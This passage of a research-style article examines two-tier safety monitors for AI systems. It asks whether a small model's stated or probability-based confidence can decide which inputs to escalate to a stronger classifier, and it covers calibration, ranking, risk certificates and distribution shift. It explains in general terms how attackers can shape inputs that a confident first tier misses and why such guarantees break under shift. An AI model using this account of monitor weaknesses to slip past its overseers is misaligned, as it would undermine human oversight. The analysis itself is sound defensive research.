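# Can a weaker model's self-reported confidence decide when stronger oversight is needed?

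## How a two-tier monitor decides what to escalate

A two-tier monitor checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system, usually for signs of misuse. The first tier, a small, cheap model, checks everything. The second tier, a stronger and more expensive model or a human reviewer, checks only what the first tier passes on. Passing a case on is called escalation ("deferral" in much of the machine-learning literature), and a sequence of models that works this way is called a cascade. Most of what a chatbot receives is harmless, so a decent first tier can close most cases alone, but it is hard to pick out the ones it should escalate.

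*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-tier monitor that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, built to catch requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first tier is a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of the internal numbers (activations) that Claude already computes while writing a reply into a harm score. When the score exceeds a set level, the exchange goes to the second tier, a separate classifier that Anthropic trained from a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a trial on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. So the second tier flagged about 1 of every 100 exchanges it received.

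A two-tier monitor avoids running the stronger classifier on everything mainly because that would be expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every interaction with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service. A probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the extra computation for the whole two-stage system at about 1%. When the first tier is itself a language model, the cost of screening is no longer negligible. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of screening web requests for attacks,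 calculates that screening ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year with one model and $614,000 with a more expensive one. Paying people to review that many requests would be unrealistically expensive.

A checker gives a false positive when it labels a harmless input harmful, and a false negative when it misses a harmful one. Most checkers first give each input a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which that score counts as harmful. A lower threshold means fewer false negatives but more false positives.

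The right balance between false alarms and missed attacks depends on what happens after a request is flagged. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are very rare and a false alarm can get in the way of an ordinary user. In the first tier of a cascade, a false alarm does much less harm because it only triggers a second check. Cunningham and colleagues' first stage can therefore flag far more traffic than anyone would want to refuse, which makes a weaker model good enough for that stage. A false negative in the first tier, however, does not get a second check.

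### Two probabilities and two rules

"Confidence" can mean either the probability that the input is harmful (*p*) or the probability that the model's own verdict is right.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, show how to read *p* from a guard model, a language model that developers have trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Before it writes a word, such a model assigns a raw score, or logit, *z* to every possible next word. The calculation keeps only the scores of the two labels and rescales them so that they add up to one:

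$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If *p* is the probability that an input is harmful, a "harmful" verdict is right with probability *p* and a "harmless" verdict with probability 1 − *p*. A model that always picks the likelier label therefore has confidence max(*p*, 1 − *p*), which never falls below 0.5. Inputs with *p* = 0.02 and *p* = 0.98 get opposite verdicts with the same confidence, 0.98. The distinction between *p* and confidence matters when an operator asks a model to rate how sure it is from 0 to 100, because the model could report either one unless the instruction is precise.

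Each quantity has its own escalation rule. Under the uncertainty rule, the system escalates when confidence in the verdict is low, meaning that *p* lies in a middle band. This rule is standard in research on cascades. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) defines it for any number of labels, with the largest predicted probability as the confidence. The paper also derives the best possible rule, which takes account of the second model's errors as well. Kramár and colleagues use a version of the uncertainty rule in which the two edges of the band can move separately. The probe's verdict stands if *p* is below the band ("harmless") or above it ("harmful"), and a language model decides if *p* is inside it.

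Under the suspicion rule, the system escalates whenever *p* exceeds a single threshold, usually a low one. Anthropic's probe works this way.

Three invented scores show where the rules part. Suppose the uncertainty band runs from 0.10 to 0.90 and the suspicion threshold is 0.10.

| Harm probability *p* | Confidence in the verdict | Uncertainty rule | Suspicion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | Not escalated; passes as harmless | Not escalated; passes as harmless |
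| 0.50 | 0.50 | Escalated | Escalated |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | Not escalated; blocked on the first tier's verdict | Escalated |

The two rules differ only at 0.97. The uncertainty rule saves a call to the second tier there but lets confident false alarms stand. The suspicion rule makes the call, so the second tier can clear a harmless user. Which rule is better depends on how often the first tier is wrong near the top of its scale and how much harm a wrongful block does.

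At a score of 0.02, neither rule escalates the input. If the input is an attack, it is a confident miss, meaning a harmful input that the first tier labels harmless with high confidence. As long as the lower edge of the band equals the suspicion threshold, the two rules let through exactly the same inputs, so switching from one to the other does not reduce confident misses. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would catch this attack, but it would also escalate every harmless input that scores between 0.01 and 0.10, and the budget for the second tier limits how far an operator can lower it. *Escalate or Close*, for instance, starts from the budget and sets the threshold so that the first tier escalates 5% of harmless traffic.

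### Calibration is not ranking

Whether a confidence score is any good can mean several things, and researchers measure them separately.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: among verdicts with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of how far a model departs from this is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts *N* verdicts into *M* bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin *B*, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of verdicts in it:

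$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Say a model gives 60 verdicts at 95% confidence, of which 51 (85%) are right, and 40 verdicts at 70% confidence, of which 28 (70%) are right. The first bin is off by 10 points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. Liu and colleagues treat an ECE above 10 points as poor. Figures from different papers are only roughly comparable because the choice of bins affects the result. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width, while *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) uses a smoothed version without fixed bins.

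Confidence ranks answers well if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves are. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the standard measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), as a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. Error-detection AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with ties counting as half a win. A score of 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every incorrect one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

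Papers on safety classifiers often report a different AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input gets a higher *p* than a randomly chosen harmless one. This is useful for evaluating the suspicion rule, but evaluating the uncertainty rule requires the error-detection AUROC. A good value of one does not guarantee a good value of the other.

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 verdicts and reports 90% confidence in every one. All the verdicts fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 90%, so the ECE is zero, which means perfect calibration. But every pair of a right and a wrong verdict is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, and the confidence score is useless for deciding which verdicts to escalate. A cut-off below 90% escalates nothing, and one above 90% escalates everything. An operator who can escalate only 100 verdicts has to pick them at random and will catch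 about 10 of the 100 errors.

A poorly calibrated model can also separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones perfectly. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time, but assigns 99% confidence to every right verdict and 98% to every wrong one. Its ECE is very poor, at nearly 39 points, but its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 98.5% would escalate every error and nothing else.

Real models show the same split, though less neatly. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares two ways of training a model to report confidence and finds similarly low ECE for both in most cases. But with few labelled examples, one of them produces a model that ranks answers worse, apparently because the model has learned little beyond the average accuracy. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation* tests a correction that maps raw confidence scores onto observed accuracy. One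 of these scores is based on the probability of the whole answer. For a small model, Qwen-3-4B, on trivia questions, the correction cut that score's ECE from 63.7 points to 5.5 but barely changed its AUROC, which went from 0.738 to 0.736. This is roughly what one should expect, because a correction that only stretches or squeezes the scale doesn't change the order of the answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the correlation between ECE and AUROC across many language models is generally low, and close to zero for some kinds of confidence.

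Ranking matters more than calibration for choosing what to escalate. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC, a ranking measure, because models' self-reported confidence is often on the wrong scale and AUROC ignores scale. Calibration lets an operator read a threshold as a real error rate and estimate the consequences of a given setting. But an operator with a sample of labelled traffic can find a workable threshold without it, and recalibration can't make a score useful if the score carries no information about errors.

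Two more measures, coverage and risk, describe how a classifier performs at a given threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the classifier keeps its own answer, and risk is its error rate on those inputs. In a cascade, coverage is the share of inputs that the first tier does not escalate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, studied image classifiers that may decline to answer. One of their networks was wrong on about 6.5% of pictures in a standard ten-category test when it had to answer every time. When it kept only its more confident answers, about 79% of the total, the error rate fell to 0.9%. Plotting risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows how the error rate on the kept answers changes as more inputs are escalated.

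Low risk can be misleading in monitoring because harmful inputs are rare. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a first tier that labels everything harmless with full confidence has 100% coverage and a risk of 0.01%, but it misses every attack. Error-detection AUROC has a milder form of the same problem because it pools misses with false alarms, which may be far more numerous. Evaluating a monitor therefore also requires escalation recall, the share of harmful inputs that the first tier passes on. Under the uncertainty rule, this figure needs careful interpretation because attacks that the first tier blocks outright also count as not passed on.

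### Where cascades come from

Cascades are older than language models. Viola and Jones (2001) used one to find faces in photographs in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, and acknowledged that an earlier face detector had a similar two-network design. Almost no patch of a photograph contains a face, so their first stage was a short test of about 60 processor instructions. They in effect applied the suspicion rule, lowering the test's threshold until it passed every face in a validation set, along with 40% of the patches without one, and left the rest of the sorting to later stages.

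*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied the idea to paid language models. Its system asks a cheap model first and moves on to a more expensive one if the answer's reliability score is too low, which is closer to the uncertainty rule. The system matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost. The reliability score came from a separate small model trained to predict whether an answer was correct, not from the cheap model itself.

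The inputs that matter most to a safety monitor often come from someone trying to get past its first stage, unlike photographs of faces or questions about the news. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method can guarantee a level of risk only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample used to set the threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues list a shift between training and test data among the conditions under which confidence-based escalation can fail, and an attacker has a strong incentive to cause such a shift. The two questions about a small model's confidence are therefore whether it ranks the model's errors below its correct verdicts on ordinary inputs, and whether it still does so when someone has written the input to deceive the model.

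## How well a small model's stated confidence predicts its errors

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asks the model for an answer letter and a whole number in a fixed format. A short program then splits a reply such as "B, 85" into the answer and a confidence of 0.85. This score is called stated confidence, or "verbalized confidence" in the literature. Getting it requires only a text interface, which is useful because many companies that sell access to a model don't reveal the probabilities behind its words. The number also comes in the same reply as the answer, so it adds very little to the cost of a query.

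A model sometimes fails to report a usable confidence. Ten of Shen's eleven models followed the required format more than 96% of the time, but Llama 3.2 1B did so only 27.7% of the time, and even a more lenient parser could recover a confidence from only 71.6% of its replies. Shen's policy escalates the replies that remain unreadable. This is a safe default for a monitor, but with a model like Llama 3.2 1B it would use up much of the second tier's budget.

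Early work on model confidence was encouraging. Kadavath, Olah, Kaplan and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were formatted suitably. The researchers measured confidence by the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, not by numbers it writes. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked chat models to state their confidence as a number. The numbers from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude were typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling the same models' answers, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

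Even for these models, which were some of the strongest of their day, calibration depended heavily on the questions. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4's ECE was 2.4 points on trivia and 35 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Asking for a stated confidence helped much less consistently with Llama 2 70B, the one open model in the study.

### Eleven small models on two tests

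The first tier of a monitor is usually a much weaker model than GPT-4. Shen tested eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each answered 1,471 grade-school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, for 25,168 predictions in total. Shen used 200 questions from each test to fit corrections and thresholds, and the rest to measure performance. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options before running anything, because the correct option always came first in the version Shen started from, and always picking the first letter would have scored 100%.

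These are seven of the 22 combinations of model and test. The last two columns concern recalibration and risk certificates, which come up below.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Error-detection AUROC | ECE as stated (points) | ECE after Platt scaling (points) | Share of answers kept under a 20% risk certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.477 | 63.1 | 6.0 | No certificate |
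| Gemma3-1B | ARC | 25.5% | 0.516 | 68.7 | 3.0 | No certificate |
| Llama3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.519 | 40.1 | 6.7 | No certificate |
| Gemma3-12B | ARC | 89.2% | 0.509 | 6.8 | 5.1 | No certificate |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | 87.9% | 0.579 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC | 91.8% | 0.655 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.629 | 12.9 | 7.1 | 43.6% |

For models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the error-detection AUROC was between 0.477 and 0.531, so their stated confidence was about as useful as random guessing for telling right answers from wrong ones. The highest values in the study were 0.655 for Qwen2.5-14B on ARC and 0.640 for Gemma3-12B on TruthfulQA. Even an accurate model's confidence can be a poor guide to its errors. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence hardly distinguished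 those answers from the 10.8% it got wrong.

Stated confidence barely varies with model size. The median was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and test. Larger models are better calibrated mostly because their accuracy is higher and so closer to their stated confidence.

A simpler prompt gave an even more lopsided result. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them state a percentage confidence after each answer. On average, 91.7% of the readable confidences were 95 or higher. Two models never went below 50 in more than 500 answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, but it depended largely on the few answers that were not at the top of the scale. If 97% of answers share one confidence value, a threshold can escalate either at most the other 3% or everything. All seven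 models failed the criteria for a usable signal that Cacioli had set in advance.

Asking the models to choose from a list of ten phrases, such as "Almost certain", didn't help. With that prompt, five of the seven models got fewer than 5% of the trivia questions right, apparently because the instruction to classify their confidence disrupted their answering. Both of Cacioli's prompts were minimal, so a more elaborate one might get more informative confidence ratings from the same models. Their confidence did carry some information, since it was lower on average for harder questions.

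Harder questions also make overconfidence worse. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, the models in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

Stated confidence can predict errors far better in much stronger models. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, measured an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet 5 on trivia. The models made only nine and eight errors, respectively, on 99 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both are far above chance (0.5). Stated confidence predicts errors poorly in small models, but this is not inherent to asking for a number.

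The wording of the request mattered even for these two models. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again in equivalent words, the stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of the answers. A cascade using that threshold would have sent those inputs to a different tier. Shen reran three models on TruthfulQA with a reworded prompt and got AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.58. One of the three, Qwen2.5-14B, had scored 0.629 in the main run.

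### What recalibration can repair

When a model's stated confidence is too high, it can be corrected with a formula fitted on labelled examples. Shen proves that a large class of such corrections cannot improve the choice of what to escalate.

Correcting a model's stated confidences does not change their AUROC or the available combinations of coverage and risk if the correction is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher input always gives a higher output. Each threshold on the original scale then has a matching threshold on the corrected scale that keeps the same answers. For example, suppose a correction changes the confidences of three answers from 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 to 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.90 on the original scale and a threshold of 0.55 on the corrected scale both keep the first two answers and escalate the third.

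Temperature scaling is the most common correction of this kind. It converts a confidence *c* to log-odds, divides by a single number *T* (the temperature) and converts the result back:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A confidence of 0.9 becomes about 0.55 at temperature *T* = 10 and about 0.505 at *T* = 100. It never reaches 0.5, because any confidence above 0.5 has positive log-odds, and dividing them by a positive temperature keeps them positive. So if a model always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than 50% of the time, no temperature can calibrate it. Its ECE, in percentage points, stays above 50 minus its accuracy.

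Temperature scaling cannot fully calibrate many small models. In eight of Shen's 22 combinations of model and dataset, the fitted temperature reached the highest value allowed. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 22.4%, temperature scaling cannot reduce the calibration error below 27.6 points, and the error after scaling was 28.3 points.

Platt scaling adds a second number, *b*, that shifts all the log-odds up or down:

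$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

A negative *b* can move a whole set of confidences below one half. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 68.7 points to 26.2, and Platt scaling cut it to 3.0. The AUROC stayed at 0.516, as the proof implies, because Shen's fitted values of *a* were all positive, which makes the correction strictly increasing. After Platt scaling, an operator would know quite accurately that a typical answer has about a 25% chance of being right, but would have almost no idea which answers are right.

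A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function instead of a smooth curve. It calibrated about as well as Platt scaling, but it merges neighbouring confidence values, which leaves fewer possible thresholds. Shen's models used about 20 distinct values on average, and isotonic regression reduced these to about five, and in the worst cases to one.

Corrections also have to be fitted separately for each model and task. In the 14 combinations where temperature scaling could work, one shared temperature left an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 15.7 points, and one temperature per task left 15.5. Fitting one for each model on each task reduced it to 7.2.

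### Turning a threshold into a guarantee

An operator could choose a confidence threshold that kept the error rate low on a labelled sample. But that rate may be lower than the true error rate by chance, especially if the sample is small. Shen therefore calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, using Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method.

Suppose the first tier keeps *n* = 200 answers in the labelled sample and makes no errors. If its true error rate were *r*, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *r*)²⁰⁰. The method looks for the value of *r* at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Any higher error rate would make the clean sample even less likely, so this value is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

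$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.49\%$$

This holds for one threshold chosen in advance. An operator who tries 20 thresholds and picks the best has 20 chances of being misled by luck. The simplest protection is to divide the permitted 5% by 20, which leaves 0.25% for each threshold:

$$r = 1 - 0.0025^{1/200} \approx 2.95\%$$

With 95% confidence, the threshold that the operator picks has a true error rate of at most 2.95% on the answers it keeps. Searching through 20 thresholds roughly doubles this limit.

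If the sample contains errors, the same reasoning uses the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer. With 200 kept answers and 20 thresholds, a 20% limit on the error rate allows at most 24 errors, an observed rate of 12%. A 10% limit allows at most 8, an observed rate of 4%. None of Shen's models had an error rate that low overall, and their confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to select a large enough subset that did.

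At a risk budget of 20%, three of the 22 combinations earned a certificate, all three with larger Qwen models. The guarantees held on the test questions:

- Qwen2.5-14B could keep 99.8% of its ARC answers, with an actual error rate of 8.1%.
- Qwen2.5-7B could keep 93.3% of its ARC answers, with an error rate of 10.8%.
- Qwen2.5-14B could keep 43.6% of its TruthfulQA answers, with an error rate of 14.2%.

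At 10%, no combination earned a certificate, partly because the sample was small. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.2% of the ARC test questions, so several thousand labelled questions instead of 200 would probably have been enough to certify it. Chance may also have decided some cases at 20%. On ARC, Qwen2.5-7B got a certificate and Gemma3-12B did not, even though Gemma3-12B was slightly more accurate. Both models would be expected to make 22 to 24 errors in 200 questions, right at the limit for a certificate.

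The two ARC certificates are due more to accuracy than to confidence. Qwen2.5-14B would have met the 20% budget on ARC by answering every question, whatever its confidence. Confidence helped more on TruthfulQA. The model was wrong on 21.5% of all questions, which is over the budget, and the threshold reduced this to 14.2% on the answers it kept. Reaching that rate meant escalating 56% of the questions, which caught about 71% of the errors, compared with 56% if the same number had been escalated at random. The improvement is real, but it requires far more escalation than a monitor like Anthropic's uses, whose first tier escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

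### When the inputs change

Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, the certificate holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the labelled sample. Shen tested what happens when they don't by choosing thresholds on ARC for a 20% error budget and applying them to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama3.1-8B's threshold kept 95.9% of its answers, and about half of those were wrong.

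Refitting the temperature for the new task helped when the scale of the confidence scores was the only problem. Gemma3-12B went from 12.6 points over budget to 0.9, but the share of answers it kept fell from 99.4% to 34.8%. Llama3.1-8B stayed about 30 points over because its confidence on TruthfulQA barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.519), which rescaling can't fix.

Other studies find the same weakness in guarantees of this type, including some for scores that rank errors better. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a guarantee fitted on the original mix of questions failed in 31% to 39% of trials after a shift towards harder ones. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, certified thresholds for small models with the Clopper–Pearson method and then changed the subject matter, the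 mix of correct labels or the list of options. They computed confidence from the models' answer probabilities, not from stated numbers. The guarantee was supposed to fail at most 10% of the time, or in about 3 of their 27 tests, but thresholds on the highest answer probability exceeded the error target in 5 to 15. A score trained on several signals failed in only 3 to 5, though Saeed and colleagues point out that no guarantee is possible for kinds of shift missing from the calibration data.

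The order of the inputs can matter too. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tested several methods in sixteen settings that presented ordinary medical and maths questions, with their wording unchanged, in deliberately unfavourable orders. Learn-then-Test, the family of methods that includes Shen's procedure, accepted no answers in ten settings and broke its error budget in four of the other six.

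An attacker can choose what to send after the operator sets the threshold, and isn't limited to reordering questions. A certificate based on last month's traffic is therefore no evidence about an attack that someone writes next month in response to the monitor.

The certificate also limits the wrong quantity for this purpose: the average error rate on everything the first tier keeps. That rate can be low even if the first tier misses every attack. When attacks are rare enough, a random sample of 200 inputs will almost certainly contain none, and a first tier that calls everything harmless will receive the 2.95% certificate from the worked example. A more useful certificate would use a sample of only known attacks. If the first tier escalated all 200 of them at a threshold fixed in advance, the operator could be 95% confident that it escalates at least 98.5% of attacks from the same source.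 This would be a useful check against familiar attacks, though it wouldn't cover new ones either.

### Training models to state better confidence

Training might improve the ranking even if recalibration can't, because it changes which answers get high confidence. Cacioli (April 2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli then trained it to state a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all.

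The plan failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. A filter meant to stop the model from learning wrong answers caused the failure. It removed all 893 questions on which the model's most frequent answer was wrong, and these made up nearly all the examples with a low confidence target. The target in the remaining examples was almost always 95%, so the model learned to report 95% confidence.

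Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter, and the AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not from practice with the format. The retrained model used almost only two confidence values, 5% and 95%. Answers with 95% confidence were right 77.1% of the time, and those with 5% confidence 22.3%. Escalating every answer with 5% confidence would catch about 77% of the errors and require escalating half the inputs.

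That is a useful signal by the standards of small models, but it comes from one model and one training run, and the analysis was not preregistered. Accuracy on trivia fell by 7.5 points here too. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge that was not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

Larger projects use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and a reward strengthens the better ones. Ordinary rewards count only whether the answer is right, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that such training makes calibration worse. The paper's remedy, RLCR, adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is

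$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.04 at 20%. In principle, a model minimizes its average penalty by stating its actual chance of being right, such as 60% for a question it gets right 60% of the time.

Rewards can reinforce low confidence scores only if the model sometimes gives them. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Before any confidence training, fewer than 5% of the models' replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers came with high confidence. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for a confidence value shrinks in proportion as the model uses that value less often. Even after training with confidence rewards, the three most common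 values often accounted for 70% to 90% of all replies. When a model trained with RLCR moved from an easier maths test to a harder one, its accuracy fell by 39.1 points, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The confidence target for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and a score of 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. If the model solves a question 60% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The training set contains equal numbers of examples for each target value, which keeps the low values that Cacioli's filter removed. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones.

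For Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, the results on eight maths tests were well above anything in Shen's study. The AUROC was 0.719 before training, 0.824 after RLCR alone and 0.863 after CalibSFT followed by RLCR. On eight tests of other kinds of question, which the training did not cover, the corresponding figures were 0.657, 0.694 and 0.713, so less than half of the improvement carried over to unfamiliar material.

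Wang and colleagues also applied Shen's certificate. On maths at a 10% risk budget, where none of Shen's combinations had qualified, RLCR could keep 31.4% of answers alone and 62.6% when combined with CalibSFT. On the other tests, none of the five reinforcement learning methods qualified on its own, even at a 20% budget. With CalibSFT first, the methods could keep between 16.8% and 22.8% of answers, compared with 54.5% for a perfect ranking of the model's answers. These certificates used labelled samples from the same tests, so they show how well the ranking works on new subjects, but not whether a threshold set on one subject would hold on another.

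The most favourable result for stated confidence comes from a small cascade in the same paper. Qwen3-8B answered 4,828 maths questions and passed those with low confidence to a stronger model, Qwen3.7-Flash. Sending every question to the stronger model gave an accuracy of 82.6%. With both training stages and a permitted loss of two percentage points, the system escalated 39.2% of questions and reached 82.5%. So on ordinary questions from a familiar field, a small model's stated confidence can be used to decide what to escalate with almost no loss of accuracy, provided that the model has been trained to state it well.

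An attack on a monitor is unlikely to resemble a familiar maths question. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what training a model to predict its own accuracy teaches it about unfamiliar questions. They trained ten small models to do this on factual multiple-choice questions. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. Part of the difference may come from a change in method, since the untrained models stated their confidence in words, while the trained models' estimates were read from their internal activations with a linear probe.

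On questions close to the training data, the estimates followed the models' real accuracy. On questions further from it, they followed how strongly each model favoured one answer over the others. Accuracy and the strength of this preference usually rise together, but a model can also reliably pick the same wrong answer. On unfamiliar medical topics, the trained Qwen3.5-9B gave high estimates to many questions that it almost always got wrong. Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be impossible to detect from inside the model, because it can be as confident in a false answer as in a true one. If the first tier of a monitor consistently mistook a new kind of attack for a harmless request, it would miss those attacks with high confidence, and confidence training would be unlikely to lower that confidence unless the training data included something similar.

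## Confidence read from token probabilities, self-checks and internal activations

The confidence a model states in text is only one sign of how sure it is. An operator may also be able to read the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. The operator can ask the model whether its answer is true, ask it the same question several times, or train a small classifier on its internal activations.

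| Method | What the operator needs | Extra cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's text | A few more words of output |
| Token probability, margin or entropy | The probabilities of the possible labels | Almost none |
| Self-check, P(True) | The probabilities of "True" and "False" | A second, short run of the model |
| Agreement between samples | The model's text | One more run for each extra sample |
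| Linear probe | The model's activations, and labelled examples for training | Almost none once trained |

### The probability of the answer

When a first tier labels inputs "safe" or "unsafe", the softmax formula for the harm probability *p* depends on nothing but the difference between the two logits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

Logits of 1 for "safe" and 4 for "unsafe" give *p* = 0.95, so the verdict is "unsafe" with a confidence of 0.95. The formula leaves out every other word, so *p* does not show whether the model was about to write something else, such as a refusal.

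The same probabilities yield two other common scores. The margin is the gap between the two most likely labels. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the labels:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With two labels, all three scores rank inputs in the same order of certainty, so the choice between them makes no difference to escalation. A confidence of 0.95, for example, always means a margin of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.29 bits. With more labels, such as several types of harm, the rankings can differ. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same highest value, but the first set is less certain by margin (0 against 0.25) and the second is less certain by entropy (1.5 bits against 1).

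An answer of several words has a probability for each token, and the operator has to combine these into one score. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), a study of cascades, compares scores based on the average, the minimum and the margin, among others. An average can hide one very doubtful word in a long answer, while a total penalizes long answers.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated confidence with the average token probability of the answer. The two models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, have about 2 billion parameters each and accept both images and text. Each had to identify the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options each time. Ferdous then repeated the test with six kinds of image damage, such as blur, glare and low light, at three levels of severity.

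On clean images, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.49, and its internal confidence with an AUROC of 0.92. But the model got 99% of the images right, so both figures depend on a single error. The 0.92 means only that internal confidence was lower for this one wrong answer than for about 92% of the right ones. Ferdous gives an interval of 0.86 to 0.97, but it comes from resampling the same error, so it doesn't account for how internal confidence might differ on other errors.

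The conditions with more errors are better evidence, and internal confidence also had a higher AUROC than stated confidence in those. Under strong glare, the model made about 13 errors, and the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for internal confidence. When Ferdous shrank the images severely and enlarged them again, the model made about 8 errors, and the AUROC was 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.95 for internal confidence.

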